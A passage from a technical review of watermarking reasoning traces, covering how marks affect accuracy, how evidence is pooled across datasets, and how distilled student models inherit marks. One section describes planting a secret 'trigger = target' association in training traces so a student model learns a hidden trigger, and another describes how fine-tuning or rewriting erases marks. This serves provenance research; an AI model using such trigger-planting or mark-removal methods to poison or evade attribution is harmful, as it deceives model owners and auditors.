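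A watermark in the trace is also useless to anyone who never sees the trace. A provider can return only the answer, or the answer with a summary of the reasoning. The summary is a new text with new windows, so the trace's mark doesn't carry over. If a watermarked model writes the summary, the summary has its own mark, but far fewer tokens to hold it. At 0.134 nats per token, a 300-token summary guarantees an expected z of only 1.5, even if the hidden trace would have passed the threshold several times over.

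Methods designed for reasoning models run into the same limit. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) trains a watermark into the way a model reasons. Its detector uses the probabilities that the service returns for certain tokens, and the paper excludes services that hide the chain of thought completely. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) presents ReasonMark, which separates reasoning from answering and uses the trace to guide a watermark placed in the answer. Every user receives the answer, but for code and mathematics it is also the part with the fewest free tokens.

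## Whether marking a trace harms the reasoning

In a trace, a watermark gets much of its signal at points where the model could plausibly continue in several ways, often with words such as "wait", "but" and "suppose". At some of these points, the choice of word also affects the direction of the reasoning. If the watermark key affects whether the model writes "so" or "wait", it may also affect whether the model accepts a wrong result or checks it.

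### Choices of plan and choices of wording

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the tokens of a trace into two groups. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer the solution, such as "let's try a different approach". Execution tokens are all the others, including those in calculations, substitutions and formatting. The researchers identified the planning phrases by collecting short phrases from successful solutions, grouping those with similar meanings and keeping the groups that appeared in the most solutions.

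The worry that a watermark could harm reasoning has some basis, because planning tokens had higher average entropy than execution tokens during reinforcement learning. But the vast majority of tokens in a trace are execution tokens, and the entropy of a planning phrase comes partly from its wording. For example, "Let's try a different approach" and "maybe there is another way" express the same plan. The researchers therefore measured the variety of plans separately from token entropy, and found that plans could become more varied while token entropy fell. A watermark should leave the solution intact if it changes only the wording, but could alter the answer if it changes the plan.

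### Why a distortion-free mark should not lower average accuracy

A model's accuracy on a problem is the total probability of the responses that solve it. If a watermark preserves the probability of every complete response, averaged over keys, it also preserves average accuracy. This includes the tokens where the model plans its approach, so if the unmarked model takes the right approach 90% of the time, the marked model does too, on average.

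Preserving the probability of each token separately may not fully preserve the probabilities of complete responses, because repeated windows can cause loops. Sander and colleagues note that ordinary sampling at those windows fixes this.

An average over keys can also hide large effects of a single key. Kim and colleagues prove that a watermark can't carry a message if it leaves every next-token distribution unchanged under each key, because the tokens would then be independent of the message. They also tested two multi-bit schemes, ArcMark and BiMark, under a fixed key, and found that the probability of some set of next tokens differed from the unwatermarked model's by 46 to 65 percentage points. Their own scheme, SimpleMark, limits this difference to a chosen budget, such as 5 points.

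The effects of one key should largely cancel out over many different problems, but not over repeated attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, ten independent attempts include a correct one 97% of the time. With a single Gumbel-max key, all ten attempts are identical, so the chance stays at 30%. Sander and colleagues warn that even TextSeal, which uses two keys to restore variety, may affect methods that generate several answers and pick the best.

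A green list changes the probabilities even on average. Suppose a model would take the right approach 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%. With γ = 0.5, the watermarked model takes the right approach 83% of the time at δ = 2 and 71% at δ = 5. If a solution has five such choices and no way to recover from a mistake, the chance of getting all five right falls from 59% to 40% at δ = 2 and 19% at δ = 5. A reasoning model can often notice a mistake and go back, but this makes the trace longer.

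### Accuracy of marked reasoning models

The broadest test of a distortion-free mark on a reasoning model supports the theory. Sander and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B with and without the TextSeal mark on 12 benchmarks, with up to 3,000 reasoning tokens per problem. At a temperature of 0.6, average accuracy was 70.6% in both cases. At 1.0, it was 69.1% with the mark and 69.3% without. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the marked model did slightly better at both temperatures.

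HumanEval was an exception. The mark lowered the share of problems solved from 97.0% to 93.3% at a temperature of 0.6, and from 98.2% to 94.5% at 1.0. Each drop is 3.7 points, or about six of the 164 problems, although the paper's text describes the loss on code as 1–2 points. The researchers attribute the extra failures to missing imports, not to the algorithms. The programs used type annotations such as `List[...]` without importing `List`.

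The loss did not appear when the researchers repeated HumanEval with five keys:

| Condition | Mean solved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark, five random seeds | 97.1% | 0.9 |
| TextSeal, five keys | 97.6% | 2.4 |
| TextSeal, repeated windows unmarked, five keys | 97.8% | 0.7 |

The mark did not lower accuracy on average, but results varied more from key to key, possibly because many programs begin with the same few tokens. With a given key, the same random numbers then influence whether each program starts with an import or with the function, so an unlucky key can cause many answers to omit the import. Five keys give only a rough estimate of the variation. The two experiments may also have differed in setup, since accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about 50% in the first and 88% in the second.

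The harm from repeated windows is clearer in longer traces, which even a mark that preserves each token's probability can spoil. In the test by Sander and colleagues on 5,000 mathematics problems, 48.0% of the unmarked traces passed the quality filter. The share was 48.2% with SynthID-Text and 47.0% with TextSeal, but only 39.8% with Gumbel-max, because of its repetition loops. With so many problems, a drop of eight points is far too large to be chance.

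TextSeal may also lengthen traces slightly. In the test of GPT-OSS-20B on everyday questions, marked traces averaged 240 tokens, compared with 207 for unmarked ones, and were longer in all five languages. Sander and colleagues suggest sampling variance as the cause. That seems unlikely with 6,000 questions and a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens, though the one key they used may have had an unusual effect. The quality of the answers did not seem to decline. Human raters preferred the marked answer for 643 questions and the unmarked one for 620, with no majority preference for the rest.

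Kim and colleagues tested SimpleMark's effect on accuracy using Qwen3.5-9B at a temperature of 0.6, with one attempt per problem. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The table shows the number of problems solved, and the ranges cover two versions of the scheme.

| Message | GSM8K (300 problems) | GPQA-Diamond (198) | LiveCodeBench (100) | AIME 2024 (30) |
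|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272 | 110 | 36 | 8 |
| 3 bits | 274–278 | 108–112 | 33–40 | 8–9 |
| 8 bits | 273–275 | 102–103 | 38–41 | 8–9 |

These results make a severe loss unlikely, but they don't rule out a loss of a few percentage points, because a difference of seven or eight problems on GPQA-Diamond could easily be due to chance.

### A strong bias over the whole trace

Much stronger watermarks can disrupt reasoning. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested green-list watermarks on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from United States medical licensing exams. Four reasoning models answered the questions with the watermark applied either to the whole output or only to the final answer. The table shows the results at δ = 5, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 148.

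| Model | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, answer marked | Accuracy, all marked | Length change, answer marked | Length change, all marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | −2% | +69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | +1% | +56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | +1% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | +4% | +36% |

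Marking the whole output made the models revisit questions they had already settled. In one trace, the model kept rechecking whether a patient's calcium level was normal. At δ = 3, outputs were 13–29% longer, but accuracy stayed within one point of the unmarked model's. At δ = 1, they were less than 5% longer.

Rieff and colleagues conclude that the models still generally chose the right answer, but Qwen3.5-27B lost 17.5 points at δ = 5. It may have reached the 10,000-token limit in some traces before giving an answer.

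Marking a trace can also damage the reasoning in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to look for errors such as invented medical terms and contradictions. A physician checked 650 outputs and agreed substantially with the model on invented terms, but less on misused ones. When the mark covered the whole trace, the reasoning was less efficient and its terminology less precise in all four models. Marking only the answer caused no measurable loss in reasoning quality.

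The study tested only the green list on the reasoning models, but it tested other schemes on models that reason step by step in the visible answer. With Phi-4-14B, the share of responses that were correct but contained a flagged error rose from 11.4% to 26.3% under a version of SynthID-Text, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. This version was not distortion-free because it had five candidates per match. DipMark, a distortion-free relative of the green list, raised the share by 3.6 points under one fixed key. A distortion-free mark may therefore still affect reasoning under a particular key, but the largest increase came from a scheme that changes the probabilities on average.

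Rieff and colleagues also tested whether a watermark can change a model's reasoning at a decisive point. They began the model's answer to a medical image question with a sentence that pointed towards or away from the right diagnosis, then let the model continue with or without a watermark. On one question, a helpful sentence raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3% without a watermark, but only to 38.0% with a green-list watermark at δ = 3. On another, a misleading sentence hardly affected the model without a watermark, which scored 30.7%. With the watermark, accuracy fell to 14.5% at δ = 1 and 6.1% at δ = 3.

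These drops are large, but the experiment covered only three hand-picked questions and two biased schemes. It included no marked answers without the added sentence, so the results don't show whether the drops came from an error just after that sentence or from damage later in the answer.

### Marking the whole trace or only the answer

A provider has to weigh the risk of harming the reasoning against the strength of the evidence. Marking only the answer leaves the reasoning untouched, but the watermark then cannot use the entropy of the trace.

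The medical answers offered enough free choices to carry a strong mark. With δ = 5 on the answer only, the detector caught 92–99% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the model. With δ = 1, it caught only 7–24%. A short program offers fewer free choices, and a bias strong enough to detect could break the program. The finding that answer-only marking is nearly harmless may therefore not apply to code.

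Rieff and colleagues recommend marking only the final answer. They ran their detector only on the answer in both conditions, so their comparison leaves out the main benefit of marking the trace. The loss of reasoning quality under a strong green list still supports their advice. A distortion-free mark is a better candidate for the whole trace, as long as the software uses ordinary sampling when a window repeats.

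### ReasonMark

ReasonMark, the answer-only scheme from *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, works in five steps:

1. The model writes its trace without a watermark, and the software records the next-token distribution at each step.
2. The software gives each token in the vocabulary a criticality score. The score is high for tokens that were probable when the model's predictions changed sharply and remained likely candidates later. It also rewards tokens that narrowly won or lost the competition to come next.
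3. It takes the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these embeddings vary most. This direction serves as a rough summary of what the reasoning was about.
4. While the model writes the answer, the software uses the preceding token to choose a green list. It adds 1.5 + 3s to each green token's logit, where s is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the direction. An unrelated token with s = 0 gets a bonus of 1.5, and one with s = 0.5 gets 3.
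5. After each answer token, the software shifts the direction slightly according to that token's embedding, so the direction follows the answer as it develops.

The detector counts green tokens in the usual way and needs neither the trace nor the model. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on AIME problems and GSM8K. AUC here means AUROC.

| Scheme | AIME solved | AIME AUC | GSM8K solved | GSM8K AUC |
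|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 70.03% | – | 94.01% | – |
| Green list, plain count | 69.23% | 98.16% | 92.98% | 94.11% |
| Green list, EWD | 69.52% | 99.91% | 93.67% | 95.82% |
| ReasonMark | 69.86% | 99.95% | 93.96% | 95.94% |

ReasonMark's accuracy is almost the same as the unmarked model's, but its advantage over the ordinary green list is uncertain. EWD changes only the green list's detector, so the EWD and ordinary green-list rows should have the same accuracy. They differ by 0.3 points on AIME and 0.7 on GSM8K, and ReasonMark's lead over EWD, 0.3 points on each, is no larger than these differences. Its lead over EWD in detection is also very small.

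The comparison with distortion-free schemes is harder to accept. SynthID-Text supposedly reduced AIME accuracy from 70.03% to 52.34%, but in tests by Sander and colleagues, it had no visible effect on the share of mathematics traces that passed their filter. The implementation or its settings may explain the difference.

ReasonMark also does not solve the problem of forced tokens. If the correct token has a 99.9% probability and is red, a green alternative with s = 0.5 appears 2% of the time, compared with 0.7% under an ordinary green list at δ = 2. A wrong variable name could get such a bonus if it appeared in the reasoning. The main tests covered text completion, translation and mathematics, but not code. The method also depends on the sign of the principal component, which is arbitrary. With the wrong sign, the largest bonuses would go to the least relevant tokens.

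R-CoT and BiCoT instead build the mark into a model's reasoning behaviour. Such a mark can help an owner show that a suspect model is a copy of theirs, but it doesn't show that a particular trace or answer came from that model.

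## Attributing a corpus of traces, or a model trained on it

People who train models collect traces and solutions by the thousand. A watermark that is too weak to detect in one text may be detectable in the whole collection, and a model trained on the collection can learn a weak version of it.

### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 marked mathematics solutions of 100 tokens each, with an excess score of 0.005 per token. That is slightly less than Gumbel-max gives when every token is as predictable as the "4" after "2 + 2 =". With a standard deviation of 1 per token, the expected z for one solution is 0.005 × √100, or 0.05, which is too small to detect the watermark. If the detector adds up the scores of all 500,000 tokens, the expected z is 0.005 × √500,000, or 3.5, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 5,000. Another 1,400 solutions would raise the expected z to 4.

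Pooling is much less effective when most of the text is unmarked. If only a tenth of the solutions carry the mark, the average excess falls to 0.0005 and the expected z to 0.35. Reaching z = 4 would then take 640,000 solutions. If records show where each solution came from, the tester can recover some of this loss by testing the 500 marked solutions separately, which gives an expected z of 1.1. The tester has to choose such groups before seeing any scores, or correct for the number of groups tried.

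The detector also has to count each combination of window and token only once across the whole dataset, not just within each text. Thousands of solutions share phrases such as "so the answer is". If 60% of the 500,000 tokens are repeats, 200,000 remain and the expected z falls from 3.5 to 2.2. New solutions tend to reuse phrases from earlier ones, so the number of distinct combinations grows more slowly than the dataset.

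Removing repeats can discard most of the tokens in mathematics traces. When Sander and colleagues tested student models on about 2,000 traces per watermark, 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens remained out of roughly 5 to 8 million. They used a three-token window, which they had described as long enough to make repeats rare.

Traces have enough entropy to withstand both losses. Even if the detector dropped 70% of the tokens as repeats, a dataset of 5,000 traces with 2,400 tokens each would reach z = 4 with about 2.4% of the traces marked. This assumes the minimum excess of 0.087 per token implied by the Qwen3-8B figures. The detector can also test each trace separately. A typical trace with a Gumbel-max mark has a p-value below one in a billion, so it would still be significant after a correction for 5,000 tests. Pooling therefore matters most for programs, short solutions and traces sampled at a low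 temperature.

### Testing several keys

A watermark test checks for one key. According to a company statement quoted by Android Authority, testing for Anthropic's key can't confirm that a person wrote a text or identify another company's model, which would have a different key and perhaps a different kind of watermark. Finding the source of a dataset therefore requires testing every candidate key.

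Each additional key tested adds another chance of a false match. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests. If ten providers each have five keys in use, the p-value of 1 in 5,000 from the pooled solutions becomes 1 in 100. To keep the overall false-positive rate the same as for a single z = 4 test, the best of the 50 keys has to reach a z of about 4.85, which takes roughly 47% more text. With 1,000 keys, the increase would be about 83%.

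Because the keys are secret, each provider has to run its own test. Whoever collects the results has to correct for all the tests, including those that found nothing. A provider can also score the dataset with many random keys that no model has used. If these keys produce very low p-values, something is wrong with the test, and uncounted repeats are a likely cause.

### Finding marked regions in mixed text

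A long document can contain marked passages at unknown positions. In the TextSeal tests described earlier, searching a 12,000-token document for a block of 400 marked tokens gave a corrected p-value below 1 in 10,000.

Sander and colleagues search a document in stretches of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, doubling the length each time. Successive stretches of the same length overlap by half, which gives about 4n/50 candidates for a document of n tokens, or 960 for 12,000 tokens. The software ranks the candidates by total score and computes an entropy-weighted p-value for the best ones. It then sets aside the stretch with the lowest p-value and searches the remaining text for more, up to five in all.

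The detector corrects for this search and reports the lowest of three p-values: one for the whole document, one for the best single stretch and one for several stretches combined. In the 12,000-token document, the correction multiplies the best stretch's p-value by 960, the number of candidates, and by 3, the number of tests. The correction for several stretches is much larger because it covers every way of choosing them. With 640 candidates in an 8,000-token document, choosing five multiplies the p-value by about 10¹³. This is why the search could find 400 marked tokens in three pieces but began to fail with five.

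Sander and colleagues also estimate that the search could find 800 marked tokens split into five pieces within 100,000 tokens, if each marked token scored 1.2 on average. This looks too optimistic, because without entropy weighting those 800 tokens have a p-value of around 10⁻⁷, and the correction multiplies it by about 4 × 10¹⁸.

Once a document passes the test, the software can highlight the tokens that seem to be marked. The highlighting isn't corrected for the search, so it is only an estimate of where the marked text begins and ends.

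### What a match proves

A very low p-value is strong evidence that some of the text came from a model using the key. It doesn't show who collected the text or whether they had permission. The collector may have downloaded a public dataset that someone else generated with Claude, or asked Claude to correct solutions that people wrote. If the evidence comes from pooling solutions, it also doesn't show which ones came from the model.

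A high p-value doesn't show that a dataset is free of the model's output. Anthropic announced its watermark only in August 2026, so a dataset collected in 2025 could consist entirely of unmarked Claude text. The output may also have had too little entropy to carry a detectable watermark, or someone may have edited it. If a provider marks only answers, its traces provide no watermark evidence.

A company accused of training on Claude's output can't check the accusation without access to Anthropic's detection service. Publishing the watermark key would let the company run the test itself, but would also let others forge the watermark. In a dispute, a trusted third party could run the test with the key.

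### How a student inherits a watermark

The dataset is often private, so the only available evidence is the student model trained on it. A watermark is radioactive if the student inherits a detectable trace of the key. The term comes from earlier work on images, in which researchers altered training pictures so that any classifier trained on them would carry a statistical sign of the alteration.

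*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that this also happens with text watermarks. Suppose the green list after the words "we can" contains "then" but not "now". A marked teacher writes "we can then" more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its text learns to do the same. The green list after a different pair of words is unrelated, so the student learns nothing about windows that were missing from its training data. The ordinary detector therefore finds only a weak signal in the student's text, because many of the windows there did not appear in the training data.

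If the student's weights are available, a verifier can test the student directly on the right windows by feeding it marked teacher text and recording the token it predicts at each position. The detector then scores these predictions, taking the windows from the teacher's text. If the student has inherited the mark, its predictions agree with the key more often than they would by chance.

The verifier must count each combination of window and predicted token only once, as it would for a dataset, and skip any window that appeared earlier in the same input. Otherwise, a student that never trained on the teacher's text could copy a green token from the input and appear to have inherited the watermark.

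In the main experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in total, and the researchers trained Llama-7B on datasets with different shares of marked text. The teacher used a strong green-list mark, with δ = 3 and γ = 0.25. When 5% of the training data was marked, the result depended on how much the verifier knew about that data:

| Share of the verifier's marked text that the student had trained on | Average log₁₀ p |
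|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.8 |
| 1% | −6.5 |
| 5% | −16.0 |
| 10% | below −30 |

A provider that serves many customers can't know which answers ended up in a rival's dataset, so the first row is closest to a realistic investigation. Even there, the average p-value was close to one in a million. A watermark test needs only new text from the teacher on similar subjects, whereas methods that check whether a model has memorised particular texts would require the provider to keep every answer that might have been used. However, these results come from a watermark that changes the teacher's probabilities, and it was tested on general instructions, not on code or mathematics.

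### Students trained on mathematics traces

The TextSeal experiment tested distortion-free watermarks on reasoning. Sander and colleagues removed the problems that Qwen2.5-3B could already solve, then trained it on the remaining correct DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B traces described earlier. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added parameters.

Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and TextSeal watermarks were all clearly detectable in the student model. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ when every predicted token counted equally and 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when tokens were weighted based on the square root of entropy. TextSeal had the strongest result overall, partly because more of its traces passed the quality filter. When each student trained on the same number of traces, 1,991, Gumbel-max had the strongest result.

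These tiny p-values reflect the amount of text more than the strength of the mark. A p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ corresponds to a z of about 19, which over 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens implies an excess of only 0.012 to 0.015 per token. That is about a tenth of the excess in the teacher's Gumbel-max traces, and too small to detect in a few thousand tokens.

The mark didn't make the traces less useful for training. The student solved 64.5% of GSM8K problems before training, 75.5% after training on unmarked traces, and 79.9% after training on TextSeal traces. The other students trained on marked traces scored 75.2% and 78.8%.

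The verifier in this experiment could run the student's weights, and it fed the student the same traces that the student had trained on. A company that offers its model only through an API would give a verifier neither of these major advantages.

### Detecting a student from its text

A verifier with only API access can collect the student's answers and add up the scores of tokens whose windows also occur in marked teacher text. This test, called token counting below, comes from the 2024 paper on radioactivity. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) found that token counting misses most students and developed an alternative that doesn't require exact windows to recur.

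Their method represents each collection of text by its effect on a third model, the probe. The probe is a small model that has never seen marked text, by default Qwen2.5-3B, briefly trained on about 450 unmarked teacher traces. For each answer, the software computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that describes how to adjust the probe's parameters to make that answer more likely. Texts with similar habits of wording should give similar gradients. The test has three stages:

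1. The verifier averages the gradients of the student's answers to 1,900 mathematics prompts, using the first 512 tokens of each. The teacher then answers 512 other prompts under its real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys, which it has never used to serve customers. This gives one average gradient per key.
2. Most of each gradient reflects mathematics, formatting and ordinary language, so all the keys look alike at first. To find these common directions, the software computes gradients for answers from 43 unmarked models and identifies the 100 directions in which they vary most. It then removes those directions from the student's gradient and from each key's gradient.
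3. The software measures how closely the student's remaining gradient points in the same direction as each key's, and ranks the 1,000 keys. The p-value is the share of keys, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. If four decoys beat the real key, the p-value is 5/1,000, and if none does, it is 1/1,000.

If the student never trained on marked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank among the decoys, so the test doesn't need a formula for how scores are distributed in unmarked text. The test also works with any keyed watermark, since the verifier only has to generate teacher text under each key.

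Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each window length, starting from 24 models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The teacher was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with TextSeal. The table shows the share of students detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Watermark window | Watermark Basins | Token counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
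| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

A longer window makes each exact combination rarer in the training data, so the student has fewer chances to learn it. The published SynthID-Text experiments used a window of four tokens, longer than any in this table.

The table overstates the new method's advantage because it compares the method with a version of token counting that gives every token equal weight. In a smaller test with TextSeal and one kind of student, entropy weighting raised token counting's detection rate from 28% to 60% with a window of one token and from 6% to 40% with a window of two. With a window of three, the rate stayed at 2%, while Watermark Basins detected 84%.

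More text from the student doesn't necessarily help token counting. Its power peaked within the first half million tokens and then declined, because the choices the student inherited soon recur and count only once, while new tokens without a signal keep adding noise. Watermark Basins, by contrast, improved as the amount of text grew.

### Temperature and teacher

A student inherits less of the watermark when the teacher generates its traces at a lower temperature. Chang and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-3B as the student. The table shows detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

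| Temperature of the traces | Watermark Basins, window 1 | Watermark Basins, window 3 | Token counting, window 1 | Token counting, window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 99% | 43% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 93% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 51% | 7% | 2% |

The gradient method kept most of its power even though its teacher samples all came from a temperature of 1.0. But at a window of three, it also lost about half its detections when the temperature fell to 0.5. It makes better use of a weak signal but still depends on the entropy of the traces.

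Results also varied between teachers, here with a window of three tokens and a 1% false-positive rate:

| Teacher | Watermark Basins | Token counting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 87% |

Among the last three teachers, token counting did best with the students that repeated themselves most. Students of Llama repeated 92.1% of their two-word contexts, compared with 65.3% for students of GPT-OSS. The DeepSeek row isn't directly comparable with the others, because DeepSeek's students made three passes over the training data and the others made eight.

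### When the student test fails

Watermark Basins needs most of the training data to carry the mark. With a window of three tokens, Chang and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were marked, and its detection rate passed 90% only when 75% were marked. A developer who mixes traces from several teachers could fall well below that share without trying to hide anything. The open-weight test from 2024 worked with 5% marked data, but it was run with access to the weights and a stronger mark.

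Detection also depends on the rank used in LoRA training, which sets how many parameters the method can adjust. Detection rose from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512. The main experiments used rank 512, so their detection rates may not apply to students trained with smaller ranks.

Chang and colleagues argue that the method mostly misses students that failed to learn mathematics, which would mean that escaping detection usually involves giving up mathematical ability. Their results broadly fit this, with exceptions. Students based on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of GSM8K problems, yet the method detected only 24% of these students at a window of three and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

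The verifier also has to guess what the student learned from the teacher. When tested with new questions from the original mathematics collection and a different system prompt, the method detected 83% of students at a 1% false-positive rate and a window of three. The detection rate fell to 38% on another mathematics collection, 10% on GSM8K, 4% on programming questions and 1% on general conversation. All of these students had trained on mathematics traces, so the experiments don't show how well the method would detect a student trained on code.

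Further fine-tuning can hide the mark in the student's text. Detection at a window of three fell to 1%, the chance level, after training on unmarked traces about code and science, and to 4% after training on multilingual mathematics. Detection stayed between 93% and 100% after reinforcement learning, but those runs were small and moved the weights less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did, so a longer run could have a larger effect. Rewriting the traces before training also weakens token-level marks.

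Chang and colleagues found that a small change to the student's weights along one key-specific direction destroyed the mark, while much larger changes along the direction of ordinary mathematics training did not. They call the region where the mark survives a basin and conclude that a student stays in it after further fine-tuning. The method takes its name from this claim. However, they mapped the basin for one student and one key. The evidence that fine-tuned students stay there is also limited, because the open-weight test used the same traces that the students had trained on. Chang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that this shows the students still retain those traces, not that the watermark survives in the weights. The test's results were 41 to 87 percentage points lower on held-out prompts.

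False positives are well controlled on average, but not for every key. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key wrongly flagged 4.3% of tests on unmarked models, but the worst of 1,000 keys flagged 23–26%. In a sample of this size, the worst key's rate would rarely exceed 13.5% by chance alone. A provider that uses the same key for years should therefore test it on many unmarked models before accusing anyone.

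The preparation takes a lot of computation because the teacher has to answer hundreds of prompts under each of 1,000 keys. Chang and colleagues put the time at about 450 hours on one graphics processor for a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Testing each suspect model then takes under two hours, not counting the time to collect its answers.

### Planting an association in the traces

A provider can avoid the entropy problem by marking what a trace contains instead of how the software samples its tokens. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite the teacher's traces and insert a secret association of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of them. A student trained on the traces learns the association. The provider can then test a suspect model by sending it prompts containing the trigger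 and looking for the target in its answers.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and trained three students on GSM8K traces. They ran 100 trials with 5 queries each and another 100 with 20. The table compares the planted association with a green-list watermark on all the traces.

| Student | Association, 5 queries | Association, 20 queries | Green list, 5 queries | Green list, 20 queries |
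|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 39% | 88% |

The planted association produced no false alarms on models that hadn't trained on the traces, except for a 2% rate with Llama-3.1-8B at 20 queries. The comparison favors the planted association because one answer can reveal it. Detecting a statistical watermark takes much more text, and Chang and colleagues scored about a million tokens per student. The green list also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 88.8% to 71.2%, far more than in most other tests, so its settings may have been a poor choice for mathematics.

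The false-alarm rates are uncertain because zero alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The trials also repeated queries to the same few models, so they are weak evidence of how often an unrelated model would give the target by chance. Choosing an arbitrary target makes a coincidence less likely, but unlike a keyed watermark, the method doesn't provide a p-value.

A distortion-free watermark leaves no unusual content in a trace, whereas this method adds material unrelated to the problem. Paying customers who read the trace would see this material too. Marked traces were 91.0% accurate, compared with 88.8% for the originals, but the rewriting model, GPT-OSS-120B, was much larger than the teacher and may have corrected some of its mistakes. A provider whose teacher is already its best model couldn't expect the same benefit.

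### Marking scores instead of text

Some student models write their own answers and learn from the scores a stronger teacher model gives them. They never train on the teacher's text, so there are no teacher tokens to carry a watermark. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the watermark in the scores instead.

The provider first registers a code, which is a set of preferences between equally acceptable alternatives. Some concern presentation, such as single or double quotation marks, or "Therefore" or "So" before a conclusion. Others concern method, such as solving a programming problem from the top down or the bottom up, or a geometry problem with or without coordinates. The evaluator scores answers out of 100. If an answer earns at least 60 and contains one of the two alternatives, the evaluator adds 5 points for the preferred one or subtracts 5 for the other. Reinforcement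 learning then makes the student favour the preferred alternatives.

The adjustment is at most 5 points either way, so it can't reverse the order of two answers whose original scores differ by more than 10. This protects correctness better than biasing individual tokens does.

When four preferences were trained together, students chose the preferred alternatives 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores. The effect was positive in all nine combinations of student and evaluator, and it also held on sets of code and mathematics problems that the students had not trained on. The share of problems solved rose by about one percentage point or less.

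To test a suspect model, the provider asks it to solve new problems and checks its correct answers for the registered preferences. The provider then compares the model's score with the scores of 100 reference models from the same family, all trained without the code. All eight marked students scored above every reference model, giving each a p-value of 1/101. None of the 40 models from other families crossed the threshold.

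After 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, a student model's preferred solution strategies were almost unchanged, while its preferences for quotation marks or particular words had weakened. But training aimed at removing the mark cut the strategy effect to 1.8 percentage points.

The code is less specific than a cryptographic key. Four preferences with two options each allow only 16 codes, so providers would soon have to share them. Similar codes are also hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues report that scores average zero for codes that differ in two preferences, but this follows from how the score is calculated and isn't evidence about the students. By the same calculation, scores for codes that differ in one preference average half the original. The students scored between 6.6 and 8.3 on the registered code, so half is at least 3.3, well above that code's detection thresholds of 1.15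 and 1.50. A provider could therefore mistake another provider's student for its own unless their codes differed in several preferences.

Neither planted associations nor marked scores can attribute an ordinary trace. Nine in ten of the traces Ma and colleagues used contain no planted association, and a single program that uses double quotation marks could have come from almost anyone.
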